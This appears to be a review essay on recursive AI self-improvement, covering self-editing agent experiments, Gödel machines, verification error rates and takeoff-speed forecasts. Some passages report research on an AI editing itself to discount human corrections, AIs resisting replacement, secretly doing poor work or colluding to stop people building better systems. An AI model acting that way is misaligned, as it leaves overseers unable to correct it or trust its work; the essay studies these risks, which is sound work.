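In every run, the agents soon replaced random selection with a standard statistical method that favours options that have done well or have been tried little. Later they added bonuses for variety and for recent agents, and explored more when progress stalled. But these rules did no better than the hand-written one, perhaps because they were complicated and sensitive to small changes. None of the differences was significant.

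The result suggests that making more of the meta level editable doesn't always speed up improvement. An agent can learn that a selection rule is bad only by observing many generations of offspring, and a run of 100 iterations provides few chances to do that. The hand-written rule is already based on what researchers learned from earlier experiments.

### RSIFlow and tests by other teams

*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an editable improver, the meta agent, that can also retrain the task agent's model. The task agent runs on a small open model with either four or eight billion weights, while the meta agent runs on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each of five rounds, the meta agent studies the task agent's mistakes and changes either the task agent's model weights, its scaffold or its answers. The meta agent then writes down lessons from the attempt and revises its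 own scaffold to use them. Its own model weights stay frozen.

Before any improvement, the smaller task agent averaged 37.5% across tests of programming, tool use and searching for answers. After five rounds, it averaged 45.5% with a meta agent that could not revise itself and 51.2% with one that could. The fixed meta agent thus achieved nearly three fifths of the gain that the self-revising one did. The benefit of self-revision ranged from about 11 percentage points in programming to under three in search.

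In another test, successive versions of the meta agent all worked on the same original task agent. The averages below combine the paper's results for the three fields.

| Revisions to the meta agent | What it changed | Task agent's average | Gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scaffold | 41.1 | 3.6 |
| 1 | Scaffold | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | Model weights | 47.8 | 10.3 |
| 3 | Answers | 49.8 | 12.3 |
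| 4 | Scaffold | 51.3 | 13.8 |

The last version was almost four times as effective as the first, even though both changed the scaffold. However, part of the improvement may have come from the versions' notes on repairing earlier versions of this particular agent, which might not help with other agents. Hyperagents avoided much of this problem by moving its meta agents to a new subject. The table also shows no sign of acceleration. The second revision brought a large jump, and the next two added 2.0 and 1.5 points.

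As with the Self-Taught Optimizer, the quality of the improver's ideas depended heavily on its frozen model. On one programming test, the task agent gained 24.4 points when the meta agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.9 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although all three versions could revise their scaffolds in the same way.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also ran Hyperagents on their tests. With the smaller model, it averaged 41.3%, about four points above the unimproved agent. SIA, whose choice of what to change depends on a frozen model, averaged 45.2%. The team was comparing its own system with a rival's, and SIA could also retrain the model, which Hyperagents cannot do. Still, a system with an editable improver can lose to one with a fixed improver that has better options.

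*SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) independently tested the improvement method from Hyperagents on a combat game, applying it to an existing scaffold called DeepSeek Harness. The version with an editable improver scored 1.326, about 10% higher than the 1.207 scored by the version with a fixed one. The paper describes this experiment as exploratory, so it only weakly supports the original finding.

In its main experiment, the same benchmark ran Hyperagents from its own starting point and let it edit everything. It scored 1.433, higher than either version above, but it kept no changes to the meta agent. A system can therefore have an editable improver without using it, and its good results may come entirely from other changes. To find out, researchers have to check which edits the system kept as well as its final score.

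### A better improver may not be an accelerating one

These experiments look for what *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a "recursive gain". A system makes one if the successor it helps to build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. The paper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for gains that continue along a whole sequence of systems.

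The transfer test in Hyperagents is evidence of one gain of this kind. It compares the original meta agent with only one later version, so it can't show whether successive gains are growing. The later version might be close to the best that its frozen model can support. If gains do continue, each might be smaller than the last, as happened with the self-editing searcher whose monthly rate kept falling. In Burtsev's terms, an improver can get better while the number that determines whether gains amplify stays below 1.

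*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) comes closer to testing acceleration directly. The researchers used a human-written agent to search for better agents. They then ran an "ignition test" to see whether one of the discovered agents could run the search better than the original. Each agent ran three searches of 50 steps. The average results were similar, with the human-written agent slightly ahead, but individual runs varied so much that the researchers consider the test inconclusive.

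A more decisive experiment would follow two groups of improvers over several generations. In the first, each improver would produce its successor. In the second, the original improver would produce every new version by editing the latest one. Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the tests and the computing budget. After each generation, researchers would test the newest improver's skill on task agents and problems it had never seen.

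Suppose an improver's skill starts at 100 and is inversely proportional to the computing it needs for a standard improvement, so an improver with a skill of 200 needs half as much. The original improver makes each version 10% better than the last. The table shows two possible outcomes when improvers produce their own successors.

| Generation | Original improver does all the work | Self-editing brings a single jump | Self-editing brings acceleration |
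|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 143 | 123 |
| 3 | 133 | 157 | 141 |
| 4 | 146 | 173 | 165 |
| 5 | 161 | 190 | 200 |

The first generation is the same in every column because the original improver produces it. In the third column, the second generation is 30% better than the first, but each later generation improves by only 10%. In the last column, the gains grow by a fifth each time, from 10% to 12%, 14.4% and so on. If researchers stopped after four generations and compared only final scores, they would rank the system in the third column higher, although only the one in the last column is accelerating. To detect the acceleration, they would have to compare the gains from one generation to the next.

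This would take many runs. When Zhang and colleagues transferred only the meta agent, the gains in the five runs typically differed from their average by about 7%. At that noise level, detecting the 2% difference between 121 and 123 in the second generation would take hundreds of runs. A handful might be enough to detect the 24% difference in the fifth, provided the noise did not build up across generations. Three runs of each agent, as in the ignition test, could detect only a very large effect.

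The experiment would also have to separate better methods from remembered answers. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which is about robots and other machines that act in the world, proposes having an improver revise itself twice, once with everything it has learned from earlier repairs and once without that knowledge. If the first revision produces a better successor, the knowledge was useful for improving the improver. That successor must also beat the improver that produced it on failures neither has seen. Neither Hyperagents nor RSIFlow includes all of these comparisons.

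The starting agents should already give valid answers, and the problems should be hard enough that scores don't reach a ceiling. Otherwise, a system might appear to accelerate when it has only fixed a formatting error, or to stall when it has solved all the problems. Researchers should record both the computing used and the elapsed time. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement requires more work, for example because more contributors work in parallel. A forecast of takeoff speed needs the elapsed time, while the computing used shows whether the improver has become more efficient.

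Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether stronger ones sustain the gains for more generations. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict how self-improvement develops, because its dynamics are still poorly understood. Results from such experiments would still apply only to improvers with frozen models. An improver that could also retrain the model that supplies its ideas might gain more per generation, but each generation would have to wait for a training run to finish.

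## Can a system rewrite its own improver without damaging it?

In most experiments with self-editing agents, the tests and the model stayed fixed. An agent that spoiled its own instructions got a low score, and the search could return to an earlier version. A system with no protected meta level would have no fixed part to fall back on. It would need a way to tell good rewrites of its improver from bad ones, and if checking them took long enough, it would limit how fast the system could improve itself.

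### Errors in the improver affect every later change

A mistake in task code usually does limited damage. If a program introduces a bug into its delivery scheduler, deliveries run late, the next test reveals the problem, and the improver fixes it. A mistake in the improver can be harder to fix because the improver proposes and judges all later changes, including repairs to itself.

Suppose half of all proposed changes make a system 1% better and half make it 1% worse. If a good evaluator accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 10% of the harmful ones, 100 accepted changes make the system about 2.2 times as capable. A bug in the task code that makes the system 1% worse hardly changes that result. But if an early edit damages the evaluator, and it then accepts 60% of the helpful changes and 40% of the harmful ones, 100 accepted changes make the system only about 1.2 times as capable. The fault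 would be easy to miss because the system would still be improving.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, compares errors introduced when a system rewrites itself to mutations. Errors that do no noticeable harm are hard to detect, so they can build up over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. He also cites AI researcher Hugo de Garis's concern that no higher-level structure evaluates changes to a system's top-level structures.

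### The Gödel machine accepts only proven changes

One way to prevent such damage is to require a proof that each change helps, as the Gödel machine does. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts the machine with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which measures expected future reward and takes computing time into account. It then works as follows:

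1. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time.
2. These programs can also propose new code to replace some or all of the machine's software.
3. The searcher checks whether a proof shows that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.
4. If so, the machine runs the new code.

The comparison in step 3 accounts for any better code the search might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. The comparison also covers the effects on all later rewrites, so a change that sped up the machine today but ruined its ability to evaluate later rewrites would fail. Schmidhuber therefore describes all the meta-levels as "collapsed into one". The guarantee holds only if the axioms are consistent, and it is only as good as their description of the world.

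Finding a proof can take an enormous amount of time. Suppose the shortest program that writes the necessary proof has 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possible ones, and runs for 1,000 steps. There are 10^20 programs of that length, so the search needs about 10^23 steps, or about three years on a computer that performs 10^15 steps a second. With 25 instructions, it would take more than 300,000 years. The machine can speed up its own search, but only after proving that the speedup is worthwhile.

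Many useful changes can't be proved to help. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. A more practical problem is that the value of a new training method depends on data and on a world that nobody has fully described in axioms. Schmidhuber answers that the axioms can include probabilities and that some comparisons are easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the searcher is clearly worth the short time it takes to install the change.

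Engineers adopt unproven changes all the time, which contradicts his further argument that without a proof "humans cannot do much either". The people who developed today's language models tried training methods and measured the results without first proving that the methods would work. A machine that waited for proofs would have missed most of the resulting progress.

Yudkowsky told a reader in 2008 that the Gödel machine was genuinely recursive, but that the problem was harder than Schmidhuber seemed to think. He said some of Schmidhuber's suggestions might leave the system with a protected level, but did not say which ones. One candidate is the utility function, which the machine can replace only with one that is provably better by the standard of the old one. This prevents the machine from adopting a bogus goal with easy rewards, but a mistake in the original goal could also survive every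 rewrite.

### Why a system can't simply trust its own proofs

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, creates another difficulty. Suppose an AI acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The successor will think of actions that the AI hasn't, so the AI can't check them all in advance. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe.

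The second half of this argument fails. By Löb's theorem, if T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true", T can also prove the statement itself. So T can prove this conditional only for statements it can already prove. If T could prove it for every statement, including 0 = 1, then T could prove 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. The AI therefore can't approve its successor by this argument, even though both use the same logic.

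Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in their work on "tiling agents", which are AIs able to approve successors built like themselves. In one partial solution, the first AI uses the system T plus an axiom that T is reliable. It can then trust a successor that uses T, but that successor can trust only an AI whose system is weaker than T. If the first AI started with ten levels of such axioms, the chain could continue for ten handovers, after which the last successor could not approve another.

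Yampolskiy lists Löb's theorem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, but the theorem applies only to systems that require proof. An AI that accepted strong evidence could trust its successor's logic because that logic has always worked so far, just as people trust arithmetic.

### Testing is faster, but errors add up

Schmidhuber had already built self-modifying learners that relied on testing. His "success-story algorithm" periodically undoes edits that have not been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. Suppose a learner earns one point an hour for 100 hours. It then makes edit A and earns 1.5 points an hour for 50 hours, then makes edit B and earns 1.2 points an hour for another 50. Its average since edit B is 1.2, lower than its 1.35 average since edit A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because 1.35 is higher than the lifetime average of about 1.18.

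This method judges an edit by everything that happened afterwards, including the quality of later edits, so it can catch damage to the improver. But it has to wait for the results, and the learner can influence when the judging rule runs but can't change the rule. If a system could edit its evaluator too, it would need another evaluator to judge those edits, so the highest evaluator must either stay fixed or change without a test.

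Tests also miss some harmful changes. If each accepted change independently has a 1% chance of doing undetected harm, the chance of at least one harmful change in 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The table shows how this chance grows with the number of changes.

| Accepted changes that do undetected harm | After 100 changes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
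| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Even a fairly good test can have a 1% error rate, meaning that 1% of the changes it accepts are harmful. Suppose a tenth of proposed changes are harmful, and the test rejects 95% of those and half of the harmless ones. About 1.1% of the accepted changes are then harmful. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) instead defines a test's false acceptance rate as the share of harmful changes that it accepts, which is 5% in this example.

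The faster a system changes, the lower its error rate needs to be. If 1% of changes do undetected harm, the chance of at least one harmful change reaches 50% after 69 changes. A system that makes one change a day reaches that point in about ten weeks, and one that makes a thousand a day reaches it in less than two hours.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets out two conditions for safe self-improvement to continue indefinitely. The false acceptance rates at successive steps must have a finite sum, while the chances of accepting a safe change must add up to infinity. Any constant false acceptance rate above zero fails the first condition, and a test that rejects everything fails the second. A test that accepts only changes with a valid proof of safety meets the first condition, but it meets the second only if it keeps finding proofs.

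The paper also calculates the most a test can achieve over a finite number of proposals. If the false acceptance rates can total at most B over N proposals, each proposal gets a rate of B/N. Suppose B is 0.1 and test scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for harmful changes and 2 for safe ones.

| Proposals | False acceptance rate | Chance of accepting a safe change | Changes accepted if all are safe |
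|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 37% | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 14% | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 4.3% | 43 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 1.2% | 118 |

A thousand times as many proposals yield only about 32 times as many accepted changes, because the test has to become stricter. More thorough testing can recover much of this loss. If the system averaged four independent tests of each proposal, the chance of accepting a safe change in the last row would rise from 1.2% to about 40%. But averaging reduces only random errors, so an evaluator that can't detect a certain kind of harm will miss it however often it repeats the test.

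### What rollback costs

A system that keeps its old versions, as agents with archives do, can undo harm once it detects the harm. Suppose each change takes an hour, 1% of changes do harm that ordinary tests miss, and a five-hour audit always detects that harm. If the audit finds harm, the system returns to the last version that passed an audit and redoes the work.

| Changes between audits | Chance that an audit finds harm | Sound changes per hour |
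|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.35 |

Without audits, the system would make about one change an hour, so even the best schedule reduces its speed by about a third. If the audit took 30 days and the system waited for the result, it could make at most about one sound change every 22 hours. A long audit therefore has much the same effect as a long generation time. The system could keep working during the audit, but might then have to throw that work away.

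Rollback also depends on a sound audit. If an edit damages the audit, the system won't detect that it needs to roll back. The safest arrangement is an audit that the system can't edit, which means protecting part of the meta level.

### Useful edits can make learning harder

An edit can pass a fair test and still damage the improver. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learners that choose edits by their immediate benefit on limited data. One example is a learner that fits a polynomial curve to separate two kinds of points, and can add a term whenever this raises its score.

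A curve with ten adjustable numbers can match any set of labels on ten distinct points, even labels chosen by coin toss. It then scores perfectly on those points but may have learned nothing about new ones. Each added term looks like an improvement, but the learner loses its ability to tell a real pattern from chance.

Capacity is roughly the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. The paper's main theorem is that a self-modifying learner keeps its guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, exactly when the capacity of all the models it could reach has a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule that accepts an edit only if it improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap. The cap depends on the amount of data, so a learner under this rule would sometimes have to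 wait for more data before it could grow.

The theorem's guarantee covers the worst case, so learning can still succeed when capacity exceeds the cap. Large neural networks, for example, often predict well even though they could memorize their training data. But the learner in this model can still ruin its ability to learn, even though it makes an edit only after proving that the edit raises immediate utility. A Gödel machine avoids this only if its utility function and axioms correctly account for the later losses.

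Self-editing could also make a system harder for people to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that responds to task rewards and human corrections, but edits itself to give the corrections less and less weight. If each rewrite halved their weight, people would need about 1,000 times as much correction after ten rewrites to get the same effect. The learner might still do its tasks well, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem. The paper suggests giving the learner a small batch of corrections and measuring how much it changes. It supports the idea only with a small artificial experiment, and nobody has yet shown that deployed systems lose the ability to learn from corrections in this way.

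### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy collects many other possible limits on self-improving software. One of the more convincing ones involves a question Hal Finney asked Yudkowsky: how would an AI know that a change was an improvement? The AI may have to judge a successor more intelligent than itself, and nobody knows how to test intelligence far above the tester's own.

Yampolskiy and Max Daniel both worried that an AI may be too complicated to understand itself. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle" and suggests that even a program that understood all of its code at first could lose that ability by improving itself.

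Matt Mahoney argues, in an argument Yampolskiy also reports, that a self-contained program gains very little information by rewriting itself. Anyone who has the first version and the number n can reproduce the nth version by running the program, so the nth version contains only about log(n) more bits of information than the first, or about 20 extra bits after a million generations. This limit still allows a program to become far faster, and it doesn't apply to an AI that gets new information from outside by running experiments.

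Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. If a program can't solve a problem but can rewrite itself into a program that does, the rewriting was part of a solution, so the original program could solve the problem all along. This argument leaves out how long the solution takes. A person who can build a calculator could in principle do the same sums by hand, but the calculator is still a great improvement because it is much faster.

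The "procrastination paradox" is a problem for systems that reason about their own future choices. If making a change tomorrow is as good as making it today, a system may put it off forever. But this happens only if delay has no downside, and in most practical cases it has one. Schmidhuber also offers a version of his machine that makes a change once it proves the change is at least as good as waiting, so a tie would not cause a delay.

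### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

Even if an AI could rewrite itself safely, it might have reasons not to. The usual argument for fearing a much more capable AI is that its goals may conflict with people's goals, and people don't know how to prevent this. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI considering a more capable successor would be in the same position.

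An AI might not preserve its values by copying its training goal into its successor. In Salib's example, people reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earns the reward. Its successor gets the same reward but discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but by the first AI's standards it is a failure, and it competes with the first AI for metal.

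The argument depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving itself, and making sure a successor shares its goals. Salib expects them to come in that order, because most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody can reliably control a successor's goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence the decision. He also suggests that the AIs might cooperate to stop people from building better systems.

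Salib makes an exception for an AI that can secure its successor's goals, because such an AI would have no reason to wait. He accepts that running the same AI on faster hardware would be fairly safe from its point of view, though he thinks even this might change its priorities. A small edit to the software around a frozen model also seems less dangerous to the AI's goals than training a new model.

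An AI might also take the risk knowingly. Suppose it expects to achieve 10% of what it wants if it stays as it is, because people will soon replace it. It thinks a successor would have a 30% chance of sharing its goals and, if it did, would achieve 50%. Building a successor would then achieve 15% on average, even if one with different goals achieved nothing. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running obsolete models, which makes this situation quite plausible.

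An AI that didn't care about its own survival would also have less reason to refuse, but might still have some. An AI that cared only about paper clips wouldn't mind being scrapped by a better clip maker, but it would mind a successor that preferred steel beams. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would have little reason to object to either successor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) makes the related point that an agent that considers the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its present goals will not change those goals, but one built to maximize its utility at each moment has an incentive to modify itself.

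Salib's argument also applies only to AIs that decide for themselves whether to improve. Today, companies decide when to train a new model, and existing models help under engineers' direction. A reluctant model would slow this down only if it refused to help or secretly did poor work. If AIs gained control over the decision and held back, progress would pause for an unknown time, but could still be very fast afterward.

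## Estimates of how long the transition would take

Published estimates of how long a takeoff would last range from hours to decades, partly because forecasters measure different periods. Some start from when AI can do all the programming at an AI company, others from when it can do a fifth of the world's work, and they also end at different levels of AI ability. The most detailed recent figures come from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He thinks there is a 50% chance that going from fully automated programming to superintelligence would take less than two years.

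### Early estimates

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to last weeks or hours, but *Hard Takeoff* doesn't calculate how long it would take. He wrote there that bottlenecks, lucky gains and sudden insights would make the path impossible to predict mathematically, and that recursion would amplify even small irregularities. A reader objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't claim that takeoff might take an hour or a day but not six months.

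Yudkowsky replied with the example of the asteroid Apophis. Calculating its exact path is a different problem from estimating how small a region it must pass through to hit Earth. In his view, the timescales on which people live are a similarly narrow range, so AI will probably improve over much longer or much shorter ones.

The target, a span from a month to a century, is a tiny part of a million years, but on a logarithmic scale it covers nearly a quarter of the range from a second to a million years. AI development also doesn't start at a random speed. The same reader pointed out that people would do all the early work, possibly for many years, and that the AI would still depend on the human economy for parts after that.

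Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any human, and sorts takeoffs into three classes by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing the effort put into improving the system by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort quadrupled and resistance halved, improvement would be eight times as fast.

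According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, he expects more effort to go into improving an AI once it reaches human level. Its new abilities would attract investment, its owners could buy more hardware, and the AI would eventually do much of the work itself. He also expects further improvement to become easier. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff, which could take anywhere from minutes to years, is more likely than a slow one.

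Hanson forecast a growth rate rather than the length of the transition. In a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he supposed that the next growth mode would bring a speedup similar to those of farming and industry, so that world output would double in a week to a month. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time of his fitted industrial curve by speedups of 60 to 250 gives a similar range of 9 to 38 days. Starting instead from the 15 years that output actually takes to double gives three weeks to three months. The forecast is extrapolated from very few past jumps in growth.

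Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles within one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, although he is the best-known defender of a slow one. His definition specifies the order of the two doublings but not the total time. Suppose output grows by 5%, 10%, 25% and 40% in successive years, which doubles it, and then by 100% in the fifth year. This takeoff counts as slow, even though it takes only five years to go from ordinary growth to doubling in a single year.

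### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds was written for Open Philanthropy, an American charitable funder. He modelled "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and estimated how much AI needs to do 20% of tasks and how much it needs to do all of them. As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips, so the gap between those two levels is crossed faster.

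According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do them all. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave a 10% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it in under a year, a 30% chance that this would take under three years, and a 70% chance that it would take under ten.

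These figures depend heavily on how much computation is needed to train an AI that can do essentially all mental work. Davidson's middle estimate was 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. If it were 10^31, he would give a 70% chance that AI goes from doing 20% of the economy's mental work to doing 100% in under three years, and a 40% chance that it does so in under one. Nobody has trained such an AI, so the amount needed is hard to check.

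The growth rate of effective compute matters just as much. If the gap between 20% and 100% is a factor of 10,000, closing it takes ten years when effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but less than four when it grows 12-fold a year. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raised the growth rate from 2.5-fold to 12-fold by replacing the figures in Davidson's original model with newer data from Epoch AI. It concludes that progress from today's AI to human-level AI will probably be slow, but that the next step to superintelligence will probably be fast.

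Davidson's later paper with Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimates how much AI progress could happen in a single year once AI does all AI research, rather than how long AI takes to reach a given level. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years' progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years' progress at about 20%. A year of progress here means what recent growth in computing power and better software have together achieved in a year, though in the forecast all of it has to come from better software.

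Their model has four main inputs: the initial speedup when AI takes over the research, the returns to further research, the usefulness of extra AI workers in parallel, and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated that distance partly by asking people to guess how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain. In a comment, one of them accepted that the model's range for this input is much too narrow, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. They also call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

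### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI going from automating programming to superintelligence in about a year. The group's *AI Futures Model*, from December 2025, has a slower typical takeoff but still gives a 38% chance of one at least as fast as the earlier model's median.

The new model starts with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a company's entire programming staff. Progress then depends mostly on "research taste", or how well the AI chooses experiments and learns from them. The earlier model used a rough estimate of the returns to research. For the new one, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range in other skills. This suggested that taste would improve more slowly than they had assumed.

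With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. His own estimates are 30% and 60%. He raised them mainly because the model leaves out AI's contribution to designing and making chips, and because AI workers might turn to research that needs fewer experiments. His view that the transition will probably take less than three years therefore depends on his judgement about how much to adjust the model's results.

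In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland put his median for the same interval at two years, with an 80% chance that it takes no more than about ten. His median is longer than the one year in *AI 2027* partly because his interval starts earlier, with an automated coder rather than the somewhat more capable "superhuman coder" of the old model.

Lifland also warned against estimating durations by subtracting median arrival dates. His median dates for an automated coder and for AI that matches top experts at everything were three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Suppose an automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2, 5 or 20 years, and the next step is, independently, equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10. The median is 5 years for the coder and 12 for both steps together, a difference of 7, but the median for the second step alone is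 only 2. The difference between the median dates is larger because both distributions have long tails.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) revised the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better software, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland also slightly raised his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. He based this increase on an evaluation that had not yet been published.

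Another of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, adjusted the model's results to allow for AI that speeds up chip production. He gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. These limits alone ensure that at least a quarter of his simulations finish within two years, half within five and three quarters within ten. For a quarter of the simulations, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for unknown delays. He counts takeoff as ending at expert-level AI, so these figures don't include the time from there to superintelligence.

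### The estimates on a common scale

Some of the estimates can be converted into years of earlier-pace progress per calendar year:

pace = years the progress would have taken before ÷ years it takes now

Davidson and Houlden's figures already give a pace: three years of progress in one year is a pace of 3, and ten years in one year is a pace of 10. Hanson's forecast can be converted to a pace if progress means growth in economic output, which has taken about 15 years to double. Doubling every month is then a pace of 15 ÷ (1/12), or 180, and doubling every week is a pace of 780. On the same basis, Christiano's four-year doubling is a pace of 3.75 and his one-year doubling a pace of 15.

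| Estimate | Interval | Length or probability | Basis | What improves | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | AI able to do AI theory, to far beyond humans | Hours to weeks | Judgement | A single system that rewrites itself | |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Human level to far beyond humans | More likely minutes to years than decades | Judgement | A single system or a whole project | |
| Hanson, 2008 | Industrial economy to the next growth mode | Output then doubles every week to month | Past growth modes | The world economy | 180 to 780 (output) |
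| Christiano, from 2018 | Four-year doubling of output to one-year doubling | About 1/3 chance of a fast takeoff | Judgement | The world economy | 3.75 to 15 (output) |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs, to 100% | About 3 years | Model | Companies and their staff | |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of AI research, to 100% | Under 1 year 10%, under 3 years 30%, under 10 years 70% | Model and judgement | Companies and their staff | |
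| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do all mental work, to superintelligence | Under 1 year | Judgement | Companies and their AIs | |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Up to a year after AI takes over AI research | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress, 20% of over 10 | Model and judgement | A company's AIs | Over 3, over 10 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Automated programming to superintelligence | About 1 year | Scenario supported by a model | A company and its AIs | |
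| Lifland's model, 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence | Under 1 year 26%, under 3 years 43% | Model | A company and its AIs | |
| Lifland's own view, 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence | Under 1 year 30%, under 3 years 60% | Judgement | A company and its AIs | |
| Lifland, 2026 | Automated coder to superintelligence | Median 2 years, 80% chance of about 10 or less | Judgement | A company and its AIs | |

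The remaining estimates don't include the first number in the formula, which is how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace. Lifland's median of two years from an automated coder to superintelligence would average 10 times the earlier pace if people would have needed 20 years, and 50 times if they would have needed 100.

The model behind *AI 2027* uses an estimate of how long each step would take people without AI, called "human-only time". It then simulates how much AI would speed up the work along the way to get the calendar time. For example, suppose a step would take people ten years, and AI makes research five times as fast at the start of the step and 20 times as fast at the end. If the speedup rises by the same percentage with each human-only year of progress, the step takes about 13 months, which is about nine times as fast on average.

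*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates in the August 2026 update that AI currently makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast and that an automated coder would make programming about 20 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up by less, since programming is only part of it.

Only Yudkowsky's estimate in the table is specifically about a single system that rewrites every part of itself, and he didn't derive it from a model. The recent estimates are about companies in which AI and staff, or later AI alone, train the next AI model, so they don't directly apply to systems without a protected meta level.

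The AI Futures Project's model comes closest to representing an AI without a protected meta level, because better research taste changes how the AI finds improvements. Davidson and Houlden instead convert every gain into an equivalent number of extra workers. Neither model includes an AI that rewrites the rules it uses to judge its own changes, or the time it would need to check such rewrites or recover from bad ones.

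The agreement among recent estimates is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because Davidson was involved in four of the rows and the AI Futures Project in another four. Kokotajlo trusts the group's model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, because an intelligence explosion is "a very poorly understood phenomenon". He also thinks that disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better measurements of the inputs.

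### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from assumptions about returns. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improved. The next table shows the effect of this difference if the first doubling takes four months.

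| Each doubling takes | Research becomes 32 times as fast after | Research becomes about 1,000 times as fast after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 11 months | 13 months |
| As long as the last | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 times as long as the last | 30 months | 104 months |

The forecasters are very uncertain which row is right. In 38% of their simulations, doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the top row. The full model also includes growing computing power and better programming, so its takeoffs are faster than these figures suggest. Because computing power keeps growing, AI can reach superintelligence even if improvements in taste alone would slow to a stop.

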